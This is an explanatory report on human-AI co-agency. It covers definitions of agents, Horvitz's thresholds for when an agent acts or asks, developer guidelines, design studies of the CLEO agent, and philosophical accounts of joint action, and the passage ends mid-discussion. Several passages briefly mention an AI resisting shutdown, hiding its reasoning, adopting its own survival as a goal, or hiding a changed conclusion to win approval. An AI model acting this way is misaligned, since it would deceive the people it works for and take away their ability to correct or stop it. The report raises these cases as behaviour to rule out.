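# Human-AI co-agency: when an AI agent stops being an assistant, and how to tell

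## What separates an assistant from a co-agent?

In human-AI co-agency, a person and an AI system both start actions, shape the goals, and adjust to each other. Assistance and delegation are more familiar arrangements. In assistance, the AI helps with work that a person has started, towards a goal that the person has set. In delegation, the person still sets the goal but hands the work to the AI, with few exchanges before the AI returns the result.

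These are working definitions, and researchers use "co-agency" in several senses, some much wider than this one. An AI system that works alone for a long time can also easily be mistaken for one that has a say in what the work is for.

The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter and had a language model sort them into 13 groups. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In an agent, the model writes a request for an action, such as running a search or editing a file. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model uses that result to choose its next action, and the loop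 continues until it meets a stopping condition.

Willison considered adding to his definition of an agent that a user sets the goal, but left this out because one model can already give a goal to another. A system can therefore meet his definition whoever chose its goal, so calling it an agent doesn't establish whether it is a co-agent. By contrast, OpenAI's October 2025 definition, which Willison (2025) found much vaguer, comes close to defining delegation, since it describes a system that can do work independently on a user's behalf.

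### From symbiosis to agents

People hoped for a partnership closer than delegation before the technology for it existed. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) predicted that people and computers would think through problems together, and placed this partnership between two existing arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man", the human operator supplied all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extended the operator's arm or eye. In the half-automated control system, the remaining operators did whatever engineers had failed to automate, and Licklider observed that they helped the system more than it helped them.

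In Licklider's symbiosis between people and computers, people would set the goals and supply the motivation, "at least in the early years". They would also form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the clerical work. Licklider had a rough idea of how much clerical work there was because he had logged his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for instance by plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He acknowledged that this was a sample of one.

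Licklider wanted computers to do more than clerical work, however. One of his paper's two main aims was to have them help formulate problems, where they might reveal flaws in a person's reasoning or an unexpected turn in the solution. That gives the machine some influence over what the problem is but leaves the goal with the person, so Licklider's symbiosis falls between the assistive role and co-agency as defined here.

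Licklider also named an obstacle that has largely disappeared. He wrote that people give each other goals but had to give computers courses, meaning the exact steps in the exact order. Today a user of a coding agent states what the program should do, and the agent works out the steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). The machine's share of the work has grown from plotting graphs to writing the software, but people still mostly set the goals, as Licklider envisioned, at least in coding.

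### Initiative, autonomy, decision scope and oversight

Initiative means starting an action, a proposal or a change of plan without being asked for it. Plenty of systems that their designers describe as collaborative have little of it. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of 106 research papers, sorted the systems in them by how the AI behaved:

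- 18 acted only when a user directly invoked them.
- 34 responded to what the user did.
- 12 started actions under specific conditions.
- 9 took independent initiative.
- 33 acted "co-operatively" alongside the user.

So about half waited for the person. The last group is hard to interpret because it includes a system that summarises peer reviews for an academic who has to write an overall verdict on a paper, which is an assistive role in the terms used here.

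Autonomy is how much an agent does without human input. It is easy to measure by counting the hours or steps between human messages, but it isn't enough to separate an assistant from a co-agent, because a highly autonomous agent may still have no say over its goal. OpenAI's notion of "agenticness" similarly rates how well a system can pursue complex goals under limited supervision. Tech Policy Press' *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* treats agenticness as a measure of capability and puts the agent's relationship to its user on a separate axis.

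Decision scope covers the kinds of decisions an agent may make and how consequential they are. The most useful distinction is between planning decisions, which concern what to do, which approach to take or what counts as finished, and execution decisions, which concern how to carry out a plan. The distinction can be unclear because the same action may fit either category. For example, cutting an item from a budget is execution if nobody minds losing it, but planning if the item was the reason for the project.

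Oversight is the ability to monitor the work, review it, step in and revise it. A formal right to do so is not enough, because someone who receives forty finished pages an hour before a deadline will change very little in practice, even if they are allowed to change anything.

Three of these four terms also appear in *From Assistants to Agents*, a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* that proposes a framework for human-AI co-agency. A follow-up essay by the same author, *From Fear to Framework*, puts each of its dimensions as a question:

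- **Initiative:** who sets a process in motion?
- **Decision scope:** which decisions do people hand over, and how much hangs on them?
- **Oversight:** who is in a position to check the work, stop it or change it?
- **Responsibility attribution:** who has to answer for a result that does harm or that someone disputes?

Autonomy is not on the list, apparently by design. *Behind the Paper*, an account of why the article came about, argues that talk of autonomy can obscure the question that matters, whether institutions can still structure delegation responsibly. People may stay formally present while their roles blur until nobody is clearly responsible for the outcome. The follow-up essay applies the four questions to schools, public administration, workplaces and hospitals. For workplaces, it raises the possibility that a system which allocates tasks and ranks performance will leave managers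 with formal authority that is harder to use. The author offers these cases as illustrations of the framework and does not claim to have observed them, so they help show what to look for but are not evidence of change.

### One grant application, four arrangements

Suppose an ecologist has to write a grant application for a three-year survey of insects in twelve rivers. AI could be involved in four ways.

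| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who starts each step | Who can change the plan | Who answers for the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | The ecologist | The ecologist | The ecologist | The ecologist and the university |
| Assistant | The ecologist | The ecologist, by asking | The ecologist, sometimes after a suggestion | The ecologist and the university |
| Delegate | The ecologist | The ecologist starts the job; the agent starts the steps inside it | The ecologist; the agent may change only its method | The ecologist and the university |
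| Co-agent | Both shape it | Either | Either may propose a change, and each responds to the other's; the ecologist can overrule | The ecologist and the university |

The tool might be a spreadsheet that adds up the budget or a language model that checks the spelling, since even an advanced system can do a simple job.

An ecologist using an assistant pastes in a rough description of the methods and asks for a 200-word version. The model writes one and adds that the funder also requires a data management plan. That remark shows a little initiative, so the boundary between an assistant and a co-agent is not perfectly sharp. But the model does nothing further unless the ecologist asks, and the project itself is unchanged.

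In the evening, the ecologist tells the delegate to produce a complete draft for this funder, under €300,000, by morning. Overnight it reads the guidelines, looks up earlier surveys, prices the equipment and writes every section. It finds that the budget is 8 percent too high and switches to a cheaper sampling kit. All this could take seven hours and several hundred actions without any input from the ecologist. But the ecologist chose the twelve rivers, the three years, the funder and the test for being finished, and the delegate never considers whether this is the right application to write.

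In another version, the agent has standing access to the ecologist's old applications and to funders' announcements. Unprompted, it points out that reviewers of last year's failed application doubted the third year of fieldwork, and it proposes a one-year pilot on four rivers with a different funder. The ecologist refuses the single year because insect numbers vary too much from year to year, but likes the new funder and agrees to fewer rivers. The agent drops the pilot and redesigns the survey around six rivers over three years. It then points out that six rivers can't support the national estimate the ecologist had promised. The ecologist narrows the claim to one region, so the submitted application has a goal that neither of them started with.

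This is co-agency mostly because the agent and the ecologist adjust to each other. An agent that sent the same pilot proposal every Monday, whatever the ecologist replied, would show plenty of initiative but no co-agency. There would also be no co-agency if the ecologist accepted every proposal. The ecologist would then be close to Licklider's operators who were there to help the machine. A current name for this arrangement, in which the AI drives the interaction, is the "reverse centaur". An agent can therefore have too much say for co-agency as well as too little, so giving a machine more power doesn't always bring it closer to co-agency.

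The working definition requires only behaviour that an observer could record. Meeting it does not establish that the ecologist and the agent are also engaged in joint action in the full philosophical sense.

The last column of the table is the same for every arrangement, so responsibility can't be used to tell them apart. Willison regards accountability as the one feature still unique to human staff, and cites a 1979 IBM training slide that says "A computer can never be held accountable". If the draft contains an invented reference, the funder will write to the ecologist and the university. The arrangements differ in how well the people who answer for the work know what is in it. After the delegate's night of work, the ecologist answers for several hundred choices without having seen them. With the co-agent, the ecologist also answers for a goal that was only partly their own.

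### Why long runs do not settle it

The overnight draft is an invented case, but the logic behind it is general. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, treats autonomy and initiative as separate design choices and crosses them to get four patterns. Instruction is low on both: the person prompts, looks at the answer and prompts again. Delegation combines high autonomy with low initiative, and co-creation is high on both. The remaining pattern, low autonomy with high initiative, Weiss calls assistance. The example is a set of agents inside a text editor that comment on the writer's claims after each round of changes, without waiting for a request. (This is nearly the reverse of "assistive role" as used here, where the person starts the work.)

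Weiss illustrates delegation with a chain of agents that extracts data from research papers and analyses their abstracts. A researcher specifies the workflow and may check the output, but no human takes part while it runs. If the chain had a hundred thousand papers to process, it might run for a week. It would then be highly autonomous as measured in hours, but it would still have no say over the research question.

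The grid is based on reasoning about design, not data, so it shows that autonomy and initiative can vary independently but not how often they do. It also leaves out what an AI's initiative is about. Weiss's initiative axis records how often an AI starts something, and a system can start many things without ever affecting the goal. The example given for co-creation is a thematic analysis, which is a way of finding recurring topics in material such as interviews. Agents label passages, group the labels into themes and define the final themes, while the user revises the themes until satisfied. The agents influence the findings, but the workflow, as Weiss describes it, gives them no part in choosing the question or the method. Under the working definition, it looks more like delegation with checkpoints. Classifying it properly requires knowing what the agents' initiative was about, which decision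 scope describes.

In Anthropic's coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the person had more expertise in the subject. A natural explanation is that experts can specify a larger piece of work at once. If longer runs meant that Claude was starting to set the goal, one might expect the longest runs from people who had little idea of what they wanted. This is a correlation and other explanations are possible, but it is another reason to hesitate before treating the length of a run as a sign of partnership.

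The opposite mistake is also possible. If a chatbot had persuaded the ecologist in a single reply to study lakes instead of rivers, it would have changed the goal with almost no autonomy, and someone reading a log of working hours would have seen nothing unusual.

How people feel about an agent is a third, separate matter. The ecologist might come to call the overnight agent a colleague and say "we" about the draft, which would be worth knowing but wouldn't establish who chose the twelve rivers. How much an agent does alone, how much it shapes the goal, and how people feel about it can each change without the others, which is a reason to be cautious about any numbered scale that combines them into a single level.

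### Wider uses of the word

*From Assistants to Agents* uses "co-agency" more broadly than the working definition does, to cover action shared among people, AI systems and institutions, as well as the rules by which those institutions delegate and supervise. The overnight grant draft would count as co-agency in this broader sense, since the ecologist, the agent and the university's research office all have a part in it. It doesn't meet the working definition because the agent had no influence on the goal.

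In education, Poudyal (2026) uses "co-agency" differently again. In *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency*, it means redistributing agency from people to machines in teaching and learning, while humans always remain accountable for claims to knowledge. Poudyal allows AI to help students formulate their objectives but wants students always to control those objectives. Much of what the framework recommends would count here as a well-run assistive role. A school or hospital could therefore become "co-agentic" in either of these senses even if its AI had no real say over what anyone was trying to do.

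A drawback of the narrower definition is that it focuses on one person and one agent. *Behind the Paper* reasonably objects to this focus because an AI system's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, technical design and institutional goals. The co-agent in the grant example raised last year's reviews "unprompted", but people had given it access to those reviews and built it to look for better opportunities. If the ecologist had switched on a setting that amounted to "tell me when you see a stronger option", the proposal was partly a response to a standing request. How much of an agent's initiative is its own in any useful sense depends on what triggers it to act and who chose the trigger.

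## How does an AI agent decide when to take the initiative?

How readily an agent acts unasked can depend on an explicit decision rule, the model's training, or the product built around the model. The product determines which events start the agent and which actions need approval. Today's general-purpose agents rely mostly on training and product design. Explicit rules are older, but they make a good starting point because they quantify a trade-off every proactive agent faces between waiting too long to be useful and acting so readily that it becomes a nuisance or worse.

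### A threshold for acting

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether to build software agents that act for the user or better tools that let users act directly. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued for combining the two. In a mixed-initiative design, either the person or the system may take the lead at a given moment.

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting or check the calendar. It then waited, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct. The probability came from a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording. It was first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar.

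A probability alone doesn't determine what to do. The agent also needs to know how good or bad each possible outcome would be for the user, and there are four of them, since the user either has the goal or doesn't and the agent either acts or doesn't. Horvitz assigns each outcome a utility, meaning a number for its value, but leaves the numbers open. Suppose they are as follows:

| | User wants a meeting scheduled | User does not |
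| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent acts | 1 | 0 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If the user wants the meeting and the agent does nothing, the outcome is worth 0.2 rather than 0 because the user can still open the calendar by hand.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the meeting. The expected utility of acting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The expected utility of doing nothing is p × 0.2 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.8p. The two are equal when p = 1/1.8, or about 0.56, so the agent should act if p is higher and do nothing if it is lower.

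The same steps work for any four utilities. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user has the goal (here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8), and let C be the cost of acting when the user doesn't (here 1 − 0 = 1). Acting and waiting are equally good when p × B = (1 − p) × C, so the threshold is:

p* = C / (B + C)

How sure an agent must be that an action is wanted before taking it depends only on the ratio of the harm if the action is unwanted to the benefit if it is wanted. If the harm and benefit are equal, the agent needs to be 50 percent sure. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it needs to be 90 percent sure.

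Horvitz then adds asking as another option. Suppose a question is worth 0.8 if the user does want the meeting, slightly less than simply getting it done, and 0.7 if the user doesn't, since a needless question is less annoying than a needless appointment. Comparing the options in pairs gives two thresholds:

- Asking beats silence when p × (0.8 − 0.2) is greater than (1 − p) × (1 − 0.7), which is when p is above about 0.33.
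- Acting beats asking when p × (1 − 0.8) is greater than (1 − p) × (0.7 − 0), which is when p is above about 0.78.

So the agent stays silent below 0.33, asks between 0.33 and 0.78, and acts above 0.78. If it couldn't ask, it would stay silent in the lower part of that middle range and act in the upper part.

These thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry. The table below changes the utilities to see what happens. (One value falls below zero. Horvitz uses a scale from zero to one, but the arithmetic doesn't require it.)

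| Change to the example | Agent starts asking at | Agent starts acting at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Unwanted action worth −1, not 0 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Unwanted question worth 0.5, not 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Both of these | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Missed need worth 0, not 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

In the third row, only questions become more annoying. The agent then keeps quiet more often, but it also acts without asking more often, because asking is the best option in fewer cases. A designer who wants fewer interruptions could therefore get more unapproved actions instead. If an unwanted question were worth less than 0.25, asking would never be the best option, and the agent would go back to the single threshold of 0.56. Someone deep in other work probably dislikes both kinds of interruption, as in the fourth row, where both thresholds rise.

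Horvitz also designed LookOut to make its mistakes less disruptive and to behave like a "courteous butler". If it couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If nobody answered its question, it apologised and disappeared. Horvitz also measured how long several users spent on a message before they turned to the calendar. The delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off, and he used this pattern to time LookOut's offers.

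How well the rule works depends on how accurate the probability is. Say the agent puts p at 0.85 for a certain kind of email, but users want a meeting only 60 percent of the time. The agent will act and get an average utility of 0.6, although asking would have averaged 0.76. Somebody also has to choose the utilities. LookOut came with default values, and users could change these or set the two thresholds directly.

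The rule can't change what the user is trying to achieve. LookOut's designers decided in advance that the possible goal was scheduling, which left open only whether the user had that goal at a given moment. LookOut could take the initiative dozens of times a day and still be an assistant.

### Why an unsure assistant asks

The utilities for asking in the example (0.8 and 0.7) were arbitrary. One way to explain them is as the value of the agent's resulting action minus the bother of the question. If the user answers truthfully and the agent follows the answer, the agent always does the right thing, which is worth 1. The bother is then 0.2 for a user who wanted the meeting and 0.3 for one who didn't.

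At p = 0.5, the agent's best option without asking is to stay silent, which has an expected utility of 0.6. Knowing the answer would raise this to 1, a gain of 0.4. Asking lowers utility by 0.25 on average, so the net gain from asking is 0.15. At p = 0.95, acting without asking has an expected utility of 0.95. The answer could add only 0.05, while asking would lower utility by about 0.2, so the agent should act without asking.

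Assistance games generalise this reasoning. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game in which a person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The machine's best strategy is to treat what the person does as evidence about the goal, and to gather more evidence when a mistake would be serious. Uncertainty about the goal gives the machine a reason to check with the person, even without a separate instruction to defer.

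The person's best strategy changes too. Someone working alone would do the task as efficiently as possible, but someone working with a learner may do better to teach it by acting in a way that makes the goal obvious, even if the task takes longer. An assistance game therefore includes some of the mutual adjustment that co-agency requires.

Asking is less useful when users' answers are unreliable. Suppose users give the wrong answer one time in five, perhaps because they click "yes" to get rid of the question, and the agent does as they say. In the scheduling example, the agent should then ask only when the probability is between about 0.53 and 0.58. Asking loses most of its benefit if a product trains its users to approve everything without reading.

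In the standard assistance game, the goal belongs to the person and exists before the game starts, so the game models only assistance, however active the machine is. The machine can ask "Do you want a meeting on Tuesday?" and may even discover a preference the person never managed to put into words. It can also ask "Is this meeting a good idea?", but only to find out what the person already wants. In co-agency, the agent's contributions can change the goal itself, as when the ecologist in the earlier example went from twelve rivers to six.

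This difference relies on people having a settled goal to discover, and often they don't. A person who has only a vague idea of a web page may form a preference by looking at a draft. An agent that chooses which draft to show then influences the goal, even if its designers think it is only finding out what the person wants. Assistance games can be extended to people who learn about their own preferences over time, but it is then harder to say which of the resulting preferences the machine should serve.

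### What developers tell their models

Developers of language-model agents usually train the model with examples and feedback rather than writing down four utilities for each situation. Several also publish long documents describing the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's Model Spec as a framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. A model can fall short of what these documents describe, so they are better evidence of what developers want an agent to do unasked than of what it does.

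The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes a user's immediate request from the aim behind it. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others, Anthropic wants Claude to mention them, since the user presumably wants the whole program to work, but not necessarily to fix them. The constitution thus encourages Claude to speak up unasked but is more cautious about it acting unasked. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, similarly limits initiative by allowing the model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec itself. The model may not adopt other goals, such as its own survival, as ends in themselves. For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model to work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which can cover the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the money it may spend.

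Both companies' guidance on clarification is close to Horvitz's rule, put in ordinary language. OpenAI wants the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and often to state its assumption and carry on. Under Anthropic's guidance for long autonomous tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask without stopping work, or make choices that are easy to reverse, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. In the worked example's terms, a destructive action has a very low utility if the user didn't want it, which pushes the threshold for acting towards 1. Making a choice reversible lowers the threshold, because it raises the utility of acting when the user didn't want it.

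Both documents treat disagreement similarly. If a user wants the bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is poor, Claude can raise its concerns and should then respect the user's decision. OpenAI wants its models to push back when a request seems to run against the user's interests, but leave the final decision to them. Anthropic also lets Claude refuse to take part in something it finds unethical, as a conscientious objector would. Refusing gives Claude real power over what gets done, but only to remove an option, not to substitute a different project.

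Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is more recent and still a draft. Microsoft released it for public consultation in September 2026, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The 37-page document should guide the development of models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, so unlike the other two documents, it can't yet explain how any agent behaves.

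Microsoft's draft code bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. It also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). An agent that follows the draft therefore can't justify an unapproved step by saying that the task would otherwise go unfinished. Anthropic and OpenAI also want their models to accept being stopped. Anthropic allows Claude to object to a stop but not to resist it through deception or sabotage, and OpenAI requires the agreed scope of a long task to include a time limit or some other way for the work to end by default.

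None of the three companies wants its models to replace a person's goal with one of their own, but Anthropic and OpenAI allow them to propose goals. Microsoft's ranking seems compatible with proposals too, since a suggestion that the person is free to refuse takes no control away.

But an agent can also shape a goal through its proposals. The agent in the grant example only ever proposed things, and the goal still changed. An agent could obey all of these published rules and still be a co-agent under the working definition. The rules exclude an agent that changes the goal on its own authority, but that isn't co-agency either.

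An agent can also influence goals without proposing anything. Suppose someone tells a coding agent to make a website faster. The agent has to decide what counts as fast enough and whether removing a rarely used feature is acceptable. It may mistake these planning decisions for part of interpreting the instruction. Rules about respecting the user's decision help only if the agent recognises that there is a decision for the user to make. This seems to me the weakest point in the written rules, and longer tasks make it worse because a short instruction then has to cover more decisions.

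### Triggers and permissions

A model can take the initiative only when something starts it running. In LookOut, the trigger was the user opening an email. Other products may use a timer, an incoming message or a change to a file. The trigger affects whether people welcome the result. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ProAIDE, a programming assistant. Users opened its suggestions more often after saving a finished piece of work to the project's history than after rejecting one of the AI's edits. Finishing a piece of work is a natural break, while someone who has just rejected an edit is probably busy fixing the problem.

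Permission settings determine whether an agent can act without being asked. LookOut had a manual mode, in which it acted only when the user clicked its icon, and several automatic ones. In manual mode, users could have the icon show a red check mark whenever LookOut would have acted in an automatic mode, and could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. This let them judge its decisions before allowing it to act on its own. Coding agents commonly have a similar range of settings, from requiring the user to approve each command to letting the agent run freely.

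Horvitz noted that choosing a threshold directly implies some set of utilities, even if nobody has worked them out. A rule such as "always ask before paying" sets the threshold for acting at 1, which is reasonable only if a wrong payment is vastly worse than a needless question. The rule is crude because it treats a €3 bus ticket like a €3,000 flight, but it still works when the agent's estimate of p is badly wrong.

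Much now depends on these settings. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through the accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and made them available on December 2 to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

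Horvitz's rule suggests different thresholds for these abilities. An unwanted web search costs the user almost nothing, whereas an unwanted email can't be taken back once somebody has read it. If an unwanted search were worth 0.5 in the scheduling example and an unwanted purchase −1, the agent should search without asking once it was 50 percent sure, and buy without asking only at 89 percent. (These numbers are illustrative and say nothing about the settings OpenAI uses.)

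An agent can buy something nobody requested without changing the user's goal. If it sees a meeting in Lyon on the user's calendar and buys a train ticket, it has spent money on a plan the user already had. If it instead writes "You could settle this by phone, and then you'd have Thursday free for the report", it has done much less on its own but has suggested changing the plan. Permission settings mostly control actions such as buying and sending, and do little to control such suggestions.

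### Handing off and working alongside

Most agents take turns with their users. Working at the same time in one document is harder to organise because each has to interpret what the other is doing. Suppose a designer turns one button green while an agent is laying out the rest of the page. The designer may want only that button green, may be showing the agent what to do with all of them, or may be trying something out that the agent should ignore.

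Son and colleagues examined this problem in two studies with professional designers. In both, an agent worked directly in Figma, a design program. The designer could watch it create and change elements step by step and give it instructions by voice.

The first study had ten participants, each of whom designed a section of a web page and then a whole page. All ten said it felt like working with the agent rather than delegating to it, even though the agent wasn't good at working with them. They could see where it was going wrong, and most wanted to step in and show it what they meant. But the agent couldn't distinguish their changes from its own, so it sometimes misread or undid their work, and the participants who ran into this stopped intervening.

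The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, which tracks who made each change. It revises its plan only if the person's edits conflict with the plan or point in a new direction. Twelve designers used CLEO to fill in an empty section of an existing site and to design a page for one of three start-up ideas. The next day, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing and why.

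This produced 255 turns, where a turn is everything the agent did in response to one request. The researchers sorted what the designers did during each turn into five categories. A turn could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
| --- | --- |
| Watched without intervening | 70.2% |
| Left CLEO to it and did something else | 69.4% |
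| Worked concurrently, by editing or reusing CLEO's work or doing part of its task | 33.7% |
| Gave a new instruction | 26.7% |
| Stopped CLEO | 7.1% |

Designers very often handed work off to CLEO, even though it was built for joint work. In about 30 percent of turns, the designer just left CLEO to work alone, and in another 14 percent the designer only watched. The figure for concurrent work includes editing the same element as CLEO, but also looser collaboration, such as copying a half-finished result to use elsewhere or duplicating CLEO's work to develop a separate version. In these looser cases, the designer and CLEO work at the same time but don't necessarily adjust to each other.

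The interviews helped explain the designers' choices. Designers who didn't yet know what CLEO could do tended to watch it from start to finish, even when they saw a reason to step in. Those who did know left it alone if their own work mattered more, and went back to watching when they had nearly finished that work. To intervene, designers edited directly if showing was easier than explaining, as with spacing and alignment, and spoke if words were enough. They stopped the agent if they didn't know how to correct it or thought it couldn't do the task. Designers therefore often handed off work for only part of a single turn, which makes it hard to label a whole working relationship as delegation or collaboration.

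The designers' reasons for stepping in are more informative about goals. The most common were a drop in the quality of CLEO's work and the designer thinking of a new task for it, each in about 15 percent of turns. Something in CLEO's unfinished work gave the designer a new idea in only 11 turns (4.3 percent). These are probably the clearest cases of the agent's work affecting what the person wanted to make. The count may be too low, because designers also discovered smaller preferences while watching, but the agent still seems to have influenced the goal much less often than the designer and agent worked at the same time.

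The study was small, and it didn't test CLEO against an otherwise identical agent that ignored the designer's edits. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so we can't attribute the amount of concurrent work in the second to CLEO's tracking alone. The researchers also didn't vary the agent's speed or ability. They expect better agents to need fewer corrections, but think people would still step in to reuse unfinished work or pursue a new idea. If an agent finished a whole page in a second, the designer would have little chance to work alongside it.

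CLEO also had little initiative, since every turn began with a request from the designer. The study is therefore mainly evidence about how people and agents adjust to each other once work is under way. Son and colleagues suggest some ways to make such an agent more proactive. It could pause when the designer's cursor approaches something the agent is about to change, much as LookOut timed its offers to the user's reading. It could also notice that a designer often delegates colour choices and offer to prepare some variations. They haven't tested either idea, and the colour offer would still only help with a page that the designer had already decided to make.

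## Can a person and an AI agent act jointly in the full sense?

The designers in Son and colleagues' first study felt they were working with the agent rather than delegating to it. Whether they were right depends on what it takes to act together. Philosophers have debated this for decades, nearly always with human partners in mind. Most of their accounts require more than this report's definition of co-agency does, because they cover what the partners intend or owe each other as well as what they do.

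The debate is about what people acting together have that people merely acting side by side lack, since the two can look the same from outside. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) describes two people walking down Fifth Avenue together while a stranger happens to walk beside them. All three keep roughly the same pace and avoid bumping into each other, but only two of them are walking together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* introduces the problem with John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance.

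The accounts are easier to compare using a single case. Suppose a city's road-safety officer and an AI agent spend six weeks writing a report on cycling accidents. They agree on four chapters. The officer interviews cyclists and writes the chapter about them, while the agent analyses three years of accident records and drafts the other three chapters. The agent keeps notes between sessions, so on Monday it can work from what they decided on Friday. In the second week, the officer wants to drop the chapter on accidents after dark. The agent objects that their main recommendation, better street lighting, depends on it, and the officer agrees to keep a shorter version. This looks like co-agency under the working definition, but it may not be joint action.

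### Plans that fit together

Michael Bratman builds his account of joint action on how an individual's plans organise their life. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022) uses the example of a plan to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan creates a problem to solve (getting a ticket), rules out some options (a trip to Paris at the same time) and leaves other matters for later (the route from the airport). For Bratman, an intention is a state that plays this role. Desires don't play it, because people can reasonably want two things they can't have together, but they can't reasonably intend both.

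Two people share an intention to do something together, on this account, if five conditions hold:

1. Each intends that *they* do it, and not only that he or she does a share of it.
2. Each intends that it should happen partly because the other intends it too.
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each keeps the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
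5. All this is out in the open, in the sense that each has evidence of it.

The second condition excludes what Bratman (2014) calls the "mafia sense" of going somewhere together, in which one partner throws the other into the trunk of a car. The agent would do something similar if it changed the report's conclusion and got the officer's approval by hiding the change in an appendix.

In the cycling report, the agent's behaviour fits the first three conditions fairly well. It defended a chapter because the whole report needed it, and planned its work around the officer's interviews. Bratman argues that helping follows from the first condition, because anyone who intends that *we* finish the job has a reason to make sure the partner can do their part.

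The fourth condition is harder to apply. Bratman gives several reasons why partners' intentions might depend on each other: the trip may be no fun alone, neither may be able to manage it alone, or they may have exchanged promises. The officer needs help with three years of records, but if this agent stopped working, the officer could give its notes to another agent and continue. So the officer depends on having an agent, but perhaps not on this particular one. Shutting the agent down wouldn't show whether its intention depends on the officer's, because a program that stops when somebody ends it hasn't given up an intention. A better test is what the agent would do if the officer lost interest and left it running.

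As for openness, the officer can read the agent's notes. But a model can write down one plan and act on another, so the notes help only if they describe the plan the agent follows.

Bratman answers the worry that these conditions are too elaborate even for people by saying that most of their content can be implicit. Two travellers may consciously think only "we're going to Boston", and the rest can show in how they are disposed to act and react, such as with an "oh darn it!" when one lets the other down. This makes the account easier to apply to machines, because nobody has to find a thought about interlocking intentions inside the model. The conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. The officer and the agent act jointly if they meet them all, but they might still be acting jointly in some other way if they miss one.

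However, Bratman's theory covers only small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. The officer can overrule the agent at any time, so their relationship is closer to that of a conductor and an orchestra. Orchestras do play together, so authority doesn't rule out joint action, but Bratman didn't design the five conditions for a case like this one.

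Bratman also distinguishes degrees of cooperation. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the three features of shared cooperative activity from Bratman's 1992 paper as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to supporting each other. Bratman contrasted this with "prepackaged" cooperation, in which the partners settle their roles beforehand and then carry them out separately, without adjusting to each other. For most of the six weeks, the officer and the agent cooperate in this prepackaged way. They respond to each other mainly when they revise the outline. The overnight grant draft in the earlier example isn't even prepackaged cooperation, because the ecologist set the plan alone.

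### Commitments neither partner can cancel alone

Margaret Gilbert thinks that intentions, however well they fit together, leave out what partners owe each other. In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) imagines Jack and Sue on a walk. If Jack starts to draw ahead, Sue can call out to him impatiently or tell him to slow down, and both of them understand that she is entitled to. Gilbert argues that shared goals alone don't give her this entitlement. Suppose each wants to keep walking beside the other, both know this, and they have even told each other that this is their personal goal. Sue can now predict that Jack will try to stay close. If he doesn't, her prediction was wrong, but she has no special right to complain.

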